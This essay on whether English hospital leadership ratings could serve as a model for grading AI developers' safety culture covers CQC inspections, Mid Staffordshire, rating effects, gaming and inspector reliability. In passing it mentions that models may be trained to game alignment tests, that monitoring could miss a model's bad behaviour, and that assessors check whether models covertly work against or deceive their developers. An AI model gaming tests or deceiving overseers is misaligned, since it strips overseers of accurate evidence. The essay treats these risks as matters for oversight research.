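# Could hospital-style leadership ratings be used to rate the safety culture of AI developers?

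## How English hospitals are rated for leadership, and what rating an AI developer would involve

The Care Quality Commission (CQC) is the statutory body that registers, inspects and rates health and care providers in England. These providers include trusts, public organisations that each run one or more National Health Service (NHS) hospitals under a single board. When the CQC assesses a trust as a whole, it publishes one of four ratings for how "well-led" the trust is: outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate. To decide this rating, inspectors look at the board and senior managers, how the trust handles risk, and its culture, including whether a nurse who sees something going wrong can report it without retaliation.

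A culture rating is a published grade of an organisation's safety culture, given by an outside body. England has been inspecting the leadership and culture of its hospitals for more than a decade, but no regulator publishes a culture rating for AI developers, the few companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. As with hospitals, much of what outsiders want to know about these companies is whether a warning from inside would reach someone with the power to act, and whether that person would act. A culture rating is one way to find out.

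### From Mid Staffordshire to inspection by experts

The leadership rating grew out of a scandal at Stafford Hospital, run by the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust, where patients suffered serious neglect between 2005 and 2009. Families described relatives who were left in soiled sheets, had no help to eat and could not reach water. The board had cut staff to save money while it pursued foundation status, which gives a trust more independence from central government. Some staff raised concerns, but these led to little action. The trust looked acceptable on paper, partly because the regulator at the time relied heavily on trusts' own declarations that they met its standards.

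The government set up a public inquiry under the barrister Robert Francis, who reported in February 2013 with 290 recommendations. The hospital had rules, but Francis described a culture that tolerated poor standards, in which managers focused on targets and finances and staff had reason to keep quiet. A second review that year, by the NHS medical director Sir Bruce Keogh, examined trusts with unusually high death rates. The CQC responded to both in September 2013 with a new programme of inspections, in which clinicians and other specialists joined its own staff. By June 2016 it had inspected all 136 of England's general acute trusts and every specialist one, according to its report *The state of care in NHS acute hospitals*.

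Inspectors began to assess leadership and culture in their own right. *Exploring CQC's well-led domain*, Steward's guide for hospital boards, lists the five topics the CQC started with: vision, governance, culture and values, the engagement of staff and patients, and learning. The topics came from research by the Center for Creative Leadership and the King's Fund, a health policy charity. Steward considers the evidence behind them strong, though the King's Fund also published the guide.

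### One leadership inspection, start to finish

An assessment begins when the CQC sends the trust a request for information. Analysts compare the answers with data they already hold, such as incident reports, death rates and national surveys. Inspectors usually know the trust already. Under the CQC's (2022) guidance for trusts, one designated inspector meets senior managers at least every three months and normally attends two board meetings a year. NHS England, which oversees trusts' performance and finances, also passes its assessments to the CQC, and the CQC's *Adapting our approach to trust-level assessments of the well-led key question* keeps this arrangement.

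In an older timetable, which the CQC (2018) prepared for senior managers joining its inspection teams, the whole process took 33 weeks: nine of preparation, twelve of inspection and twelve of writing, checking and publishing. The leadership part took one week off site and one on site. Inspectors spent most of the inspection period on services such as surgery and maternity, which they usually visited unannounced to see a normal day. By the time they met the board, they had some idea of how its decisions affected the wards.

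A small team led by a member of the CQC's staff examines the board. It includes advisers with direct experience of the work, such as directors and heads of governance. The team spends up to three days on site, where it interviews board members and senior staff, holds focus groups, and reads strategies and policies. It also uses information from the trust's outside partners.

East Suffolk and North Essex NHS Foundation Trust was inspected in this way in November 2025. Inspectors gave notice, spent 25 to 27 November on site, and then gave their findings orally, according to May (2026) in *Care Quality Commission*, an update for the trust's board. The board was still waiting for the formal report in early March 2026.

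Inspectors compare their findings with eight "quality statements", which cover shared direction and culture; capable, compassionate and inclusive leaders; freedom to speak up; equality and diversity in the workforce; governance; partnerships; learning and improvement; and environmental sustainability. A trust's efforts to reduce its environmental impact count towards the same grade as its treatment of staff who raise concerns, so a leadership rating covers much more than safety culture.

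*Guidance for NHS trusts and foundation trusts*, written by the CQC and NHS England, describes good practice for each statement. Staff at every level should "feel safe to speak up without fear of detriment", and managers should act on what they hear and tell the person who raised the matter what changed. The trust should also give time and resources to its Freedom to Speak Up Guardian, to whom staff can take concerns outside the usual chain of command. For leadership, the guidance calls for a board with the right mix of skills and leaders who seek out the views of the people they lead. A trust would struggle to meet most of these expectations just by producing a document.

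Consistent with that emphasis on conduct, at least when applying the eight statements to individual hospital services, inspectors judge leadership mainly by what people say and how the organisation works, and much less by counting harm. CQC's *Well-led* lists the evidence they usually consult. Feedback from staff and leaders appears under every statement, as do the organisation's processes. Outcomes appear only under learning and improvement, and only for a few surgical services.

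The CQC scores each statement and uses the scores to set a provisional grade, which it then checks in a step it calls moderation. According to CQC's *Assessing quality and performance*, moderators consider the balance of the eight scores, the evidence of quality and safety at the trust's services, and whether those services' ratings have been rising or falling. They may use professional judgement rather than a formula. Before the CQC publishes, the trust sees a draft and can challenge errors of fact. Under the 2018 timetable, the trust had two weeks to do this and the CQC had two more to reply.

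The CQC's published findings can be blunt. It inspected Leeds Teaching Hospitals NHS Trust in June 2025, after problems in the trust's maternity and neonatal services had led to a warning notice, and that September it rated the trust's leadership as requires improvement. *Leeds Teaching Hospitals NHS Trust requires improvement following CQC inspection outcome* (Harrogate News, 2025) lists the inspectors' findings, which included detailed accounts from staff of bullying and harassment, leaders who did not always listen to concerns, and a board that was not working as cohesively as it should. The inspectors also credited the trust with strong partnerships. The interim chief executive, who had arrived in September, apologised to the staff concerned.

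Leadership ratings are often half a year out of date when they are published. Leeds got its rating in about three months, which is quick. Inspectors visited East Cheshire NHS Trust in September 2025, and the trust's *CQC Inspection Outcomes* (2026) announced its rating, also "requires improvement", on 27 March. A mental health and community trust in the south of England waited longer. Isle of Wight Radio's *Leadership At Hampshire And Isle of Wight Healthcare NHS Foundation Trust* (2026) reported its rating in July, after an inspection the previous October and November.

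### The rule in 2026

The CQC used to rate each of a trust's services on five questions (whether it was safe, effective, caring, responsive and well-led) and then combine the results, largely by formula, into ratings for each hospital and for the trust. A hospital with eight services was normally rated "requires improvement" on a question if two of them were weak on it. This method was strict, and the CQC reported that at the end of 2016 only 33% of acute trusts were good or outstanding, although 58% of their individual services were.

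A trust's only trust-level rating is now the one for leadership. CQC's *Our new assessment approach* (2024) traces the change to a consultation in 2021 and gives simplicity as a reason. Individual services keep their own ratings, as do the hospitals of acute trusts, so patients can still look up a maternity unit's rating. Trusts not yet assessed under the new arrangement still display their old ratings.

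The CQC also justifies the rule by citing a strong correlation between the quality of leadership and the quality of care. Some of the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The CQC's 2017 review of acute hospitals noted that providers with better overall ratings tended to do better on leadership, but leadership was one of the five components of the overall rating.

The CQC reviewed the rule in the winter of 2025–26, when it asked whether to bring back an overall quality rating for trusts. Opinion was divided. In March 2026, the regulator said in *Our initial response to our public consultation* that it planned to keep the single leadership rating. However, it intends to drop the numerical scores behind the rating and have inspection teams use professional judgement, guided by written descriptions of each of the four levels. Respondents to the consultation stressed that inspectors would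 need training and calibration for different teams to judge consistently.

The new system was still not ready in August 2026. CQC's *Rebuilding our regulatory approach and digital services*, published that month, describes draft frameworks still on trial and acknowledges providers' frustration with delays, inconsistent processes and ratings that may no longer reflect current performance. Another industry that adopted the CQC's method now would be copying one that the regulator is still fixing.

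### What safety culture is

Safety culture means the shared habits and expectations that determine whether people in an organisation notice, report and act on danger. In its guidance to trusts, the CQC describes a good safety culture as one with continuous learning, teamwork in which people feel psychologically safe, and support for everybody to speak up. Fair treatment is also part of a good safety culture, because staff who expect blame hide their mistakes, and the organisation then repeats them.

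During its first round of inspections, the CQC heard from every hospital that patient safety was its top priority, but too often found no effective safety culture behind the claim. Several AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the tests a new model must undergo and what the company will do if the results are alarming. Readers cannot tell from these frameworks what happens when a tester finds a problem three days before a launch, or how the company treats the tester afterwards.

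Safety culture also differs from the safety of a product, because a careful company can release a model with a flaw that nobody yet knows how to detect, and a careless one can avoid problems for years through luck. Testing a model gives information about that model, while culture also affects the company's next model and any models it uses internally and never sells.

### Rating an AI developer

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a handful of close competitors in the United States and China largely decide for themselves when a model is ready, and they run many of the tests that inform the decision. Outsiders have therefore had to rely on what employees choose to tell them. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had co-led an OpenAI team working on how to control more capable future systems, resigned and wrote publicly that safety culture at the company had lost out to product launches. OpenAI's leaders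 answered that they took safety seriously and had more to do. Outsiders had no good way to tell how fair the complaint was.

Under the proposal, outsiders would get roughly the information about AI developers that the CQC gives patients about hospitals. An independent body would inspect every developer at regular intervals, whether or not anything had gone wrong. It would hold them all to one published standard, with descriptions of good conduct as specific as those the CQC uses for speaking up, and publish each developer's grade with the reasons for it. A developer with a poor grade would face at least a deadline for improvement and a second inspection, and perhaps limits on releasing new models until it had fixed the problems.

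An inspection of an AI developer could follow the hospital sequence quite closely. Inspectors would ask for the log of safety incidents, the concerns staff raised over the past year with the outcome of each, and the minutes of the meetings that approved recent releases. They would interview directors and the heads of research, security and product, and talk to junior staff without their managers in the room. They might follow one decision from the first warning to the final approval. The developer could correct errors of fact in the draft but could not veto the grade.

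There is a serious case for rating AI developers in this way. Inspectors can examine a culture before a disaster, whereas injury counts reveal problems only after people have been hurt. Employees with doubts could take them to inspectors, not just to their own managers or a journalist. A common standard would let boards, governments, customers and recruits see how a company compared with its rivals. Mid Staffordshire also shows that a regulator can miss serious failings when it relies on an organisation's own account of itself.

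Nobody appears to have explicitly proposed a hospital-style leadership rating for AI developers, though others have proposed or tried parts of the idea. Researchers have called for independent audits of developers' safety practices. Outside groups already grade AI companies, mostly from public documents. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to promoting a healthy risk culture. None of these sends inspectors into every company to judge its culture by a common standard, with a public grade and penalties for poor results.

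Four differences between trusts and AI developers affect how well the analogy holds. The CQC's first round covered more than 150 acute trusts, but there are only a few AI developers. Hospitals can count deaths, infections and falls, while the gravest harms that people fear from AI have mostly not occurred. Trusts are legally required to accept CQC inspections, whereas outsiders who have examined an AI developer in depth have generally done so with the company's agreement. The CQC can ask a director of one trust to help inspect another, but many of the people who best understand how to build the most capable models work for the companies that would be inspected.

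## How a published rating is supposed to change an organisation

A hospital's rating leads to change only when someone acts on it, such as a chief executive afraid of losing their job, a nurse choosing where to work, or an official who can send in help. Researchers are still urging the CQC to explain how it expects its ratings to improve care.

*Evidence on what works in regulating health and social care* (Fenney, Baylis and colleagues, 2025) says the CQC should write down its "programme theory", a plain account of how it expects an inspection or a rating to produce better care. Other people can then question the theory and look for side effects. Without a written theory, the review warns, the process may become an end in itself. The CQC commissioned the review from the King's Fund while rebuilding its methods. The researchers gathered 521 publications, read 162 in full and interviewed ten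 experts from other regulators, sectors and countries. The CQC's own difficulties determined the five topics covered, so the review is a survey of literature for one client and does not test whether ratings work.

It is hard to explain how a published rating is supposed to change an organisation, partly because ratings have several purposes. A 2013 review by the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, listed five, according to NHS Providers, which represents NHS trusts: public accountability, patient choice, better performance, the prevention of failures, and reassurance. The Nuffield Trust thought ratings could improve accountability if they were simple, valid and widely reported. It saw limits to how far they could prevent failures or improve performance, which are the purposes that matter most for AI.

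### Eight ways a regulator can have an effect

Smithson and colleagues, from the King's Fund and Alliance Manchester Business School, have come closest to supplying the missing theory. Between 2015 and 2018 they studied the CQC's work in six areas of England and interviewed 170 people in hospitals, other care providers, the CQC and partner bodies. *Impact of the Care Quality Commission on provider performance* (2018) groups their findings into eight mechanisms.

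| Mechanism | Chain of events | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory | The regulator publishes its expectations, and organisations change to meet them before anyone inspects. | Before an inspection, a trust held discussions with staff about its values and behaviour. |
| Directive | The regulator tells an organisation to act, and can prosecute it or close it down. | The CQC closed a family doctors' practice. Others had known of the problems but lacked the evidence or power to act. |
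| Organisational | Contact with the regulator leads an organisation to rethink how it works, in ways that nobody ordered. | After a CQC visit, a mental health trust became much better at setting objectives and reviewing its progress. |
| Relational | Inspectors influence managers informally. | A mental health provider described its difficulties to the CQC at regular meetings and got spoken feedback. |
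| Informational | The regulator publishes or shares what it knows, and other people use it to make decisions. | Relatives looked up a care home's CQC report when choosing the home. |
| Stakeholder | The regulator's findings lead other bodies to step in. | National NHS bodies worked with a trust on problems in its inspection report. |
| Lateral | Inspection leads organisations to learn from one another. | A hospital provider encouraged its staff to become inspectors, so that they could judge their own performance better. |
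| Systemic | The regulator pools its findings to expose problems that go beyond any one organisation. | The CQC's annual report drew national attention to whether social care was sustainable. |

Smithson and colleagues found many anticipatory effects and fewer systemic ones. They also noted how much depended on the relationship between inspectors and the people they inspected. These findings are mostly based on what participants believed had changed. When the team looked for effects in performance data, they found only small and mixed ones.

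Only the informational mechanism relies directly on outsiders seeing a result. A regulator could use most of the others with an unpublished report, so anyone arguing for published grades has to show what publicity adds.

### Who would play these parts for an AI developer

Anticipation looks like the easiest mechanism to transfer to AI developers. When the CQC gives notice of a visit, a provider may review its services and fix problems before the inspectors arrive, and an AI developer could do the same. Some developers have already done something similar with their safety documents. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a set of public grades for AI developers, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published and updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. It also describes these frameworks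 as having "weak teeth", because some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or clarity about who decides.

Fenney and colleagues say that standards need to be high and detailed to have this effect. Such standards are hard to write for the models themselves because, as Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Standards for a company's conduct don't depend on those methods, since a company can record every safety concern and tell the person who raised it what happened next even if nobody can yet measure the underlying risk.

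Direction needs someone with the power to give orders, in practice a government. Illinois has made a start with its law SB 315, which from January 2028 will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Whoever gives the orders would also need some distance from politicians. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes how a White House office recently asked officials at the US government's AI testing centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, to report to it informally. The request raised concerns about the centre's independence.

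The stakeholders' role is harder to fill for AI developers. An NHS trust with a bad report gets help as well as pressure. The King's Fund (2017) observed that partner bodies often had to work together on the problems the CQC had found, because the CQC has no statutory function to support improvement directly. AI developers have no equivalent of NHS England. Investors or a large customer might demand a plan to fix the problems, but they have no duty to help carry it out, and a competitor might prefer the plan to fail.

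Several groups could use the information in a grade. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a proposal for outside bodies that would check AI systems, recommends different versions of the findings for different groups. The company and the body overseeing the checks would get the full report. A business customer would learn how a model performs in the customer's own setting, without seeing the developer's trade secrets, and the same rule would apply to checks made for insurers. The public would get a structured statement of the scope, result and limitations.

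Insurers might have the strongest reason to read a published rating closely. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), they have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic AI risks, and independent verification could make an insurance market possible. If insurers used the rating to set premiums, a developer with a poor safety culture would pay more every year. However, insurers usually set prices from past claims, and they would have none to show how much a culture rating should count.

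Much of the organisational effect would come from staff, who can use an inspection to press for changes they already wanted and quote its findings in support. The relational effect depends on whether managers will talk frankly to the inspector, and not everyone trusts the potential inspectors of AI developers. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about AI catastrophe.

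AI developers already learn some things from one another. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes how its member companies use outside assessors. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing a joint standards body to test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), which cites CNN. These efforts concern model testing. A developer would find it much more awkward to tell a rival how its managers treated an employee who tried to stop a launch. *Key Institutional Considerations* proposes sharing systemic lessons across evaluations as anonymous findings, but there are so few companies that readers might easily guess which one a finding described.

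### Reputation without customers

There is only poor evidence that ratings improve health care through customer choice, the most obvious mechanism. In theory, patients avoid a badly rated hospital, which loses income and improves to win them back. However, Smithson and colleagues found that an "inadequate" rating had little measurable effect on how many patients later used a maternity service.

Bevan, Evans and Nuti (2018), in *Reputations count*, argue that public reporting works even when patients don't switch hospitals in response, because the people who run hospitals care what others think of them. One of their cases is New York State, which publishes each hospital's death rate after heart surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. Patients in New York City had plenty of hospitals to choose from and easy access to the figures, but publication did not change the market share of hospitals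 with unusually high or low death rates. It still affected the hospitals with high death rates, which Bevan and colleagues attribute to the damage to those hospitals' reputations.

In a Wisconsin experiment, Judith Hibbard and colleagues gave some hospitals no data on their quality, gave others their results privately, and publicised the results of the rest as widely as they could. Only the publicised hospitals made considerable efforts to improve. Publicity had hurt their reputations but not their market shares. Hibbard later suggested that a report has this effect only if it appears regularly, is easy to find, and ranks performance clearly enough for everyone to see who is doing badly.

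England tried a harsh version between 2000 and 2005, giving each trust zero to three stars, mainly for meeting waiting-time targets. The press called the 12 acute trusts with no stars in 2001 the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. Wales had a similar health service and funding increases but published no ranking, and its managers widely believed that missing a target would bring extra money. In 2004, only 37 patients in England were waiting more than 17 weeks for admission to hospital. A year later, more than 7,000 in Wales were waiting over 18 months.

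This comparison is impressive, but it cannot separate the effect of shame from that of the fear of dismissal, and it concerns something easy to count. The regime also did not last, and Bevan and colleagues judge it politically unsustainable. Michael Barber, who led the prime minister's delivery unit at the time, thought that such pressure could move a service from awful to adequate but not produce excellence. Bevan and colleagues point to a more positive approach in Tuscany, where health organisations compete to be among the best and chief executives' pay reflects the results.

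Buyers choose AI models mainly on capability and price, and few seem to insist on safety information. China Economic Review (2026), in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models released by nine leading Chinese developers between 2021 and mid-September 2026. The developers had published a safety result for 31 of them. They may have run other tests privately, and SemiAnalysis did not survey buyers, but the figure would presumably be higher if customers had required developers to publish results.

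If published ratings work by affecting reputation, they could still work despite this indifference, since New York's heart patients were just as indifferent. It is harder to know whose opinion the leaders of an AI developer care about. A hospital chief executive works among other health professionals and, under the star ratings, could lose their job over a bad result. The head of an AI developer who controls its voting shares does not face that threat, and some investors may like a reputation for speed.

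A poor rating could hurt an AI developer most in recruitment. Trust leaders told NHS Providers that poor ratings directly affected their ability to recruit and keep staff, even though a nurse who leaves the local hospital may have to commute or move. An AI researcher in San Francisco can change employers without moving, and AI companies compete hard for the few people who can do the work.

Experience with existing grades is less encouraging. The Future of Life Institute publicly grades AI developers, yet leading companies have quietly backed away from some safety protocols, according to a review covered in Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). But a company can more easily dismiss a grade from people who have never been inside it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) treats deep and secure access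 to non-public information as a condition of a credible audit. If this is right, a grade based on inspection should damage a company's reputation more than one based on documents, though this is a guess.

### How ratings can backfire

Organisations may work on their grade and neglect what it measures. Smithson and colleagues met providers who put a lot of energy into passing inspections rather than improving care, and trust leaders have compared the run-up to an inspection to preparing for an exam. *Reimagining healthcare regulation to enable improvement, learning, and safety* (Kok, Clark and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Dutch surgery. When a surgeon removes part of the bowel and joins the ends, the join can leak, and the Dutch health inspectorate had hospitals' leakage rates made public. One hospital reduced its leaks while giving more patients a stoma, an opening in the abdomen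 through which waste passes into a bag, and many of those patients were hardly better off. In the United States, accreditation standards that called for routine pain assessment contributed to the overprescribing of painkillers.

AI developers publish their models' results on tests of alignment, which means how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. Cotra points out that it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game the tests. In the same way, a company could train its managers to give inspectors good answers.

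Kok and colleagues recommend that regulators keep checking how their measures affect behaviour. The Dutch inspectorate met the relevant professional society twice a year, and through those meetings they recognised the problem with the leakage figures and revised the indicator. Giving less notice of inspections also helps. An Australian expert told Fenney and colleagues that visits with about a week's warning, rather than six months', were fairly effective at making good practice routine and saved organisations paperwork. It is also harder to mislead inspectors who trace real decisions and talk to junior staff than to manipulate a statistic. Some preparation is useful whatever the motive, since a company that sets up a log of staff concerns only to pass an inspection still has the log afterwards.

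A rating may also punish honesty. Suppose one developer records forty near misses and shows them all to the inspectors, while a rival records three. If the inspectors mark down the first company, it will have good reason to record fewer next year. Fenney and colleagues cite studies of British health regulators which suggest that penalising organisations for openness about their risks can make them less open. Fear of the consequences can also lead an organisation to concentrate on looking good. This is a serious danger for a culture rating because most of the evidence is what people at the company choose to write down or say.

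The usual reply is that the regulator's manner matters. In the research that Fenney and colleagues review, a supportive style increases co-operation and a critical one hinders it. Providers also feel able to explain themselves, and think the process fair, when inspectors discuss what they see. England's star ratings got results with a punitive regime, but they are a weak counterexample because officials can judge waiting times from records of dates, whereas inspectors judging a culture need people to confide in them. Even with waiting times, hospitals gamed the targets.

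Friendliness also has drawbacks. Organisations with little to fear from inspectors may be less motivated to improve, and some inspectors give more leeway to people who seem co-operative. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by a writer at the campaign group ControlAI, similarly argues that the groups that test AI models are not independent of the companies, and that their work moves the burden of proof away from the developers. Fenney and colleagues want regulators to be able to switch between support and control as circumstances require. For an AI developer, that could mean grading how the company handled the concerns it disclosed, however many there were, and reserving the worst grade for concealment.

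The effect on recruitment can also make an organisation worse. Trust leaders told NHS Providers that a poor rating demoralised their staff, and a weak hospital that loses good nurses may get weaker. Trusts also described being stuck on "requires improvement" for years, unable to show that they had changed, because the CQC did not prioritise visiting them again. At an AI developer, the people who care most about safety are the most likely to leave over a bad safety grade. Their departure might slow the company down and strengthen a more careful competitor, but it would also leave fewer people to object to the next risky release.

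Faster re-inspection would help a company that had improved. NHS Providers suggests adding a short written qualification to the one-word grade. Smithson and colleagues found that the effect of regulation depended heavily on whether a provider was capable of improving and could get outside help. AI developers have plenty of money and talent, but no outside body has the job of helping them improve their culture.

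### Whether AI companies visibly respond to outside findings

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026 by the Belfer Center at Harvard's Kennedy School, provides some evidence on what happens when outsiders publish bad news about an AI model. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and specialist organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 findings. They classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.

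Casper and colleagues then looked for public responses and found no specific and proportionate response to 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. A response counted only if the company documented a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly connected it with the finding. The study found some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

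Under this strict test, a company that quietly fixed a flaw, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as having made no response. The 86% therefore measures how often companies made no response that outsiders could verify, and the share of problems they did nothing about could be much lower. The findings also concern models, whereas a culture rating would assess the organisation.

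The study doesn't refute the reputation argument either. Bad news scattered across hundreds of technical reports meets almost none of Hibbard's conditions, because ordinary readers can't tell from it which company is doing worst. A regular grade on a common scale would be a much better test. But the study gives reason to doubt that companies will visibly act on a finding just because somebody has published it. Casper and colleagues conclude that AI needs formal arrangements for response, repair and follow-up, like those in industries such as drugs and transport.

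The way companies describe the purpose of outside evaluation may partly explain the result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes it as a source of additional evidence for claims about models' capabilities and safeguards. This is closest to reassurance among the Nuffield Trust's five purposes, and it does not commit a developer to change anything. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which considers outside assessors working inside companies, supports publishing the assessor's recommendations with the developer's response so that readers can judge whether the proposed action is adequate. It also warns about exit clauses, which let a developer withhold adverse findings from the public and disclose only that a review took place, and which would make a rating unlikely to damage the developer's reputation.

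Fenney and colleagues caution against copying a regulatory model unchanged from one sector to another, because regulation depends on the people and organisations involved. They recommend adapting the model and running pilots that leave time to learn before the next stage. The CQC did not leave itself that time in 2023, when it changed its assessment method, computer system and internal structure at once. A pilot with AI developers could start from a written prediction, for instance that a poor grade will reduce job applications, and that the board will notice and change how the company approves releases. Researchers could check each step separately. If applications held steady, they would know early that the rating needed another source of pressure.

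## Whether inspectors agree, and who could inspect an AI developer

If another team of inspectors might have given a better grade, the board of a poorly rated organisation has an excuse to ignore the result. Researchers have tested the inter-rater reliability of the CQC's hospital inspectors, which is how far different inspectors reach the same judgement from the same evidence. Nobody appears to have run a similar test on people who assess AI developers.

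### 286 inspectors and ten extracts

In *Are inspectors' assessments reliable?*, Boyd, Addicott and colleagues (2016) surveyed people who had just helped to inspect 19 hospital trusts, between January and March 2014. The CQC, which was still piloting its new inspections, paid for the research. The survey asked each person to rate ten short extracts, edited from earlier inspection reports, on a scale from outstanding to inadequate, and to assign each to one of the CQC's five domains, such as safety or leadership. In all, 286 people judged all ten extracts, a response rate of 65%.

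Some of the extracts were hard to grade. Alliance Manchester Business School's *Can you rely on hospital ratings?*, a summary by two of the researchers, quotes one extract about managers who were "developing a plan to address bullying" after staff raised concerns in a survey. An inspector could reasonably give the managers credit for the plan or mark them down for the bullying.

Boyd and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which discounts the agreement that would happen by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two inspectors agree on 80% of extracts but would have agreed on 50% by chance, their agreement is 30 percentage points above chance out of a possible 50, so alpha is 0.6. Because ratings have an order, "good" against "outstanding" counts as a smaller disagreement than "good" against "inadequate". Klaus Krippendorff,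 who devised the measure, advised researchers to rely on data with an alpha above about 0.8 and to draw only tentative conclusions when it is between 0.667 and 0.8.

Agreement among individual inspectors was about 0.79 on the rating, which is respectable, and about 0.34 on the domain, which is poor. CQC inspectors work in teams, so the researchers also used the individual answers to simulate groups of three, four and five. In some runs the majority decided, and in others a CQC team leader's view prevailed unless the others outvoted it. Agreement among groups of five was 0.85 on the rating and 0.55 on the domain. These estimates are imprecise because they are based on only ten extracts. The 95% confidence interval for the rating runs from 0.57 to 0.95.

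Groups agree more than individual inspectors do because a majority vote cancels out some of the odd opinions. If 70% of inspectors would rate a service "good" and the rest "requires improvement", two inspectors picked at random agree 58% of the time, and two groups of five agree about 73% of the time. Voting helps little when opinion is evenly divided, as it was on one extract that 51% rated "requires improvement" and 48% "good". Two groups of five would agree on that extract only about half the time. The overall alpha can still be high because the two ratings are next to each other on the scale, but a trust's reputation may depend on which of them it gets.

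Inspectors' backgrounds explained little of the disagreement. Some people seemed generally strict or generally lenient, and people with more inspection experience sometimes disagreed more. The mix of professions in a simulated group made almost no difference to its reliability. An AI inspectorate could therefore choose inspectors for what they know, without much worry that a mix of professions would make the grades less consistent.

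### Why leadership was the hardest domain

The low agreement on domains can change a grade. One CQC team leader told the researchers that ratings had changed "quite dramatically" while the team wrote its report, because of arguments over which domain a finding belonged to. This problem would be worse in a culture rating for AI developers, because a finding judged to be only an engineering fault wouldn't count towards the grade at all. For example, if a company's monitoring software missed a model's bad behaviour for a month, inspectors would have to decide whether that was an engineering fault or a sign that nobody was paying attention.

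Inspectors had the most trouble rating leadership, according to their interviews and survey comments. A medical director on one of the teams called it the hardest domain to rate, because there was very little quantitative data and the judgement depended on what inspectors heard at one point in time. The director was also unsure whether to judge the leaders of a ward, a service or the whole system. The CQC has since partly addressed this by giving trusts a separate leadership rating, though that rating still depends heavily on what people tell the inspectors.

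Inspectors also found it hard to judge leadership separately from the other domains. Another medical director, who chaired an inspection team, thought it would "look absurd" to call an organisation well led if it had poor scores elsewhere. That view is sensible if leadership causes good care, but it means that the leadership grade may partly repeat the others. Inspectors could make the same mistake with an AI developer, assuming that its culture must be bad because its model did something alarming in a notorious incident.

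Boyd and colleagues recorded a disagreement that would come up often at an AI developer. A hospital department had had three "never events", the NHS term for serious incidents that proper precautions should prevent, in six months. One reviewer asked how anybody could call such a department good. Another replied that the steps it had taken afterwards were the best they had ever seen. The CQC's policy was to rate the current quality of a service rather than recent action or trends, but some inspectors thought this counterproductive and gave credit for improvement anyway. A body that rated AI developers would need to decide in writing, before its first inspection, whether to give such credit, because the companies will certainly have incidents and point to what they did next.

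### What the extracts could not test

Everyone in the study read the same text, so the study did not test how inspectors gather evidence. On a real visit, two teams would interview different people, read different files and attend different meetings, and a nurse might confide in one inspector but not another. Boyd and colleagues warn that uneven data collection could add to the variation in real ratings. This is a large gap for rating culture, because the evidence depends so much on who is willing to talk.

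Members of the simulated teams also never spoke to one another. The researchers watched real inspections too, where teams discussed their ratings twice a day. Members usually felt they had reached a consensus, and one team leader recalled a single disagreement across 40 ratings. But discussions sometimes ran short of time, a few people did most of the talking, and some arguments left people disagreeing more. Consensus within one team also doesn't show that a second team would have reached the same view. Some features of real inspections probably make ratings more reliable than the test suggests, since teams see far more evidence than ten isolated extracts and the CQC reviews the ratings before publishing them.

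A better test would be to send two teams to the same place. Boyd and colleagues cite an Australian study in which two accreditation teams assessed a large teaching hospital at the same time and agreed closely. Its researchers attributed this to consistent use of the standards, but they studied only one hospital. In Dutch research, however, nursing home inspectors differed significantly from one another on 14 of 25 criteria. Later Dutch work suggested that agreement might improve if inspectors first met to reach a common understanding and if more of them judged each case.

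The hospitals' own opinion of their ratings is a weaker check. Walshe, who co-wrote the study, reported in the Health Service Journal that hospital staff agreed with about 77% of the CQC's ratings. Staff tended to rate their own services higher than the CQC did, and they agreed less often with poor ratings.

An AI inspectorate could copy the study cheaply. It could write 30 or 40 short extracts about AI companies. One might describe managers who delayed a launch by two weeks after a tester objected, then launched without repeating the test. Inspectors would grade the extracts separately, compare answers and argue about the differences, and the inspectorate would rewrite its standards wherever they disagreed. A second team could then inspect one or two of the companies in parallel. Double inspection is affordable with so few companies, as it never was with more than a hundred hospital trusts.

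### The number of inspectors needed

Walshe estimated that a typical pilot inspection of a single-site hospital trust took around 30 inspectors three or four days, or about 90 person-days of fieldwork. Spending the same time on each of nine AI developers every year would take 810 person-days, or about four full-time inspectors working 200 days a year.

This estimate could be too high or too low. The 90 days covered every main hospital service, from surgery to outpatients, and the part of an inspection that deals with the board is much smaller. But the figure leaves out preparation and writing, which together took 21 of the 33 weeks in the CQC's 2018 timetable.

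AI developers may also take longer to understand. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes agreements that OpenAI signed in November with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, is sending six people to work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims about whether models could covertly work against the company. If all six work full time, that will take about 500 person-days. At that rate, nine companies would need 4,500 person-days, or about 23 inspectors.

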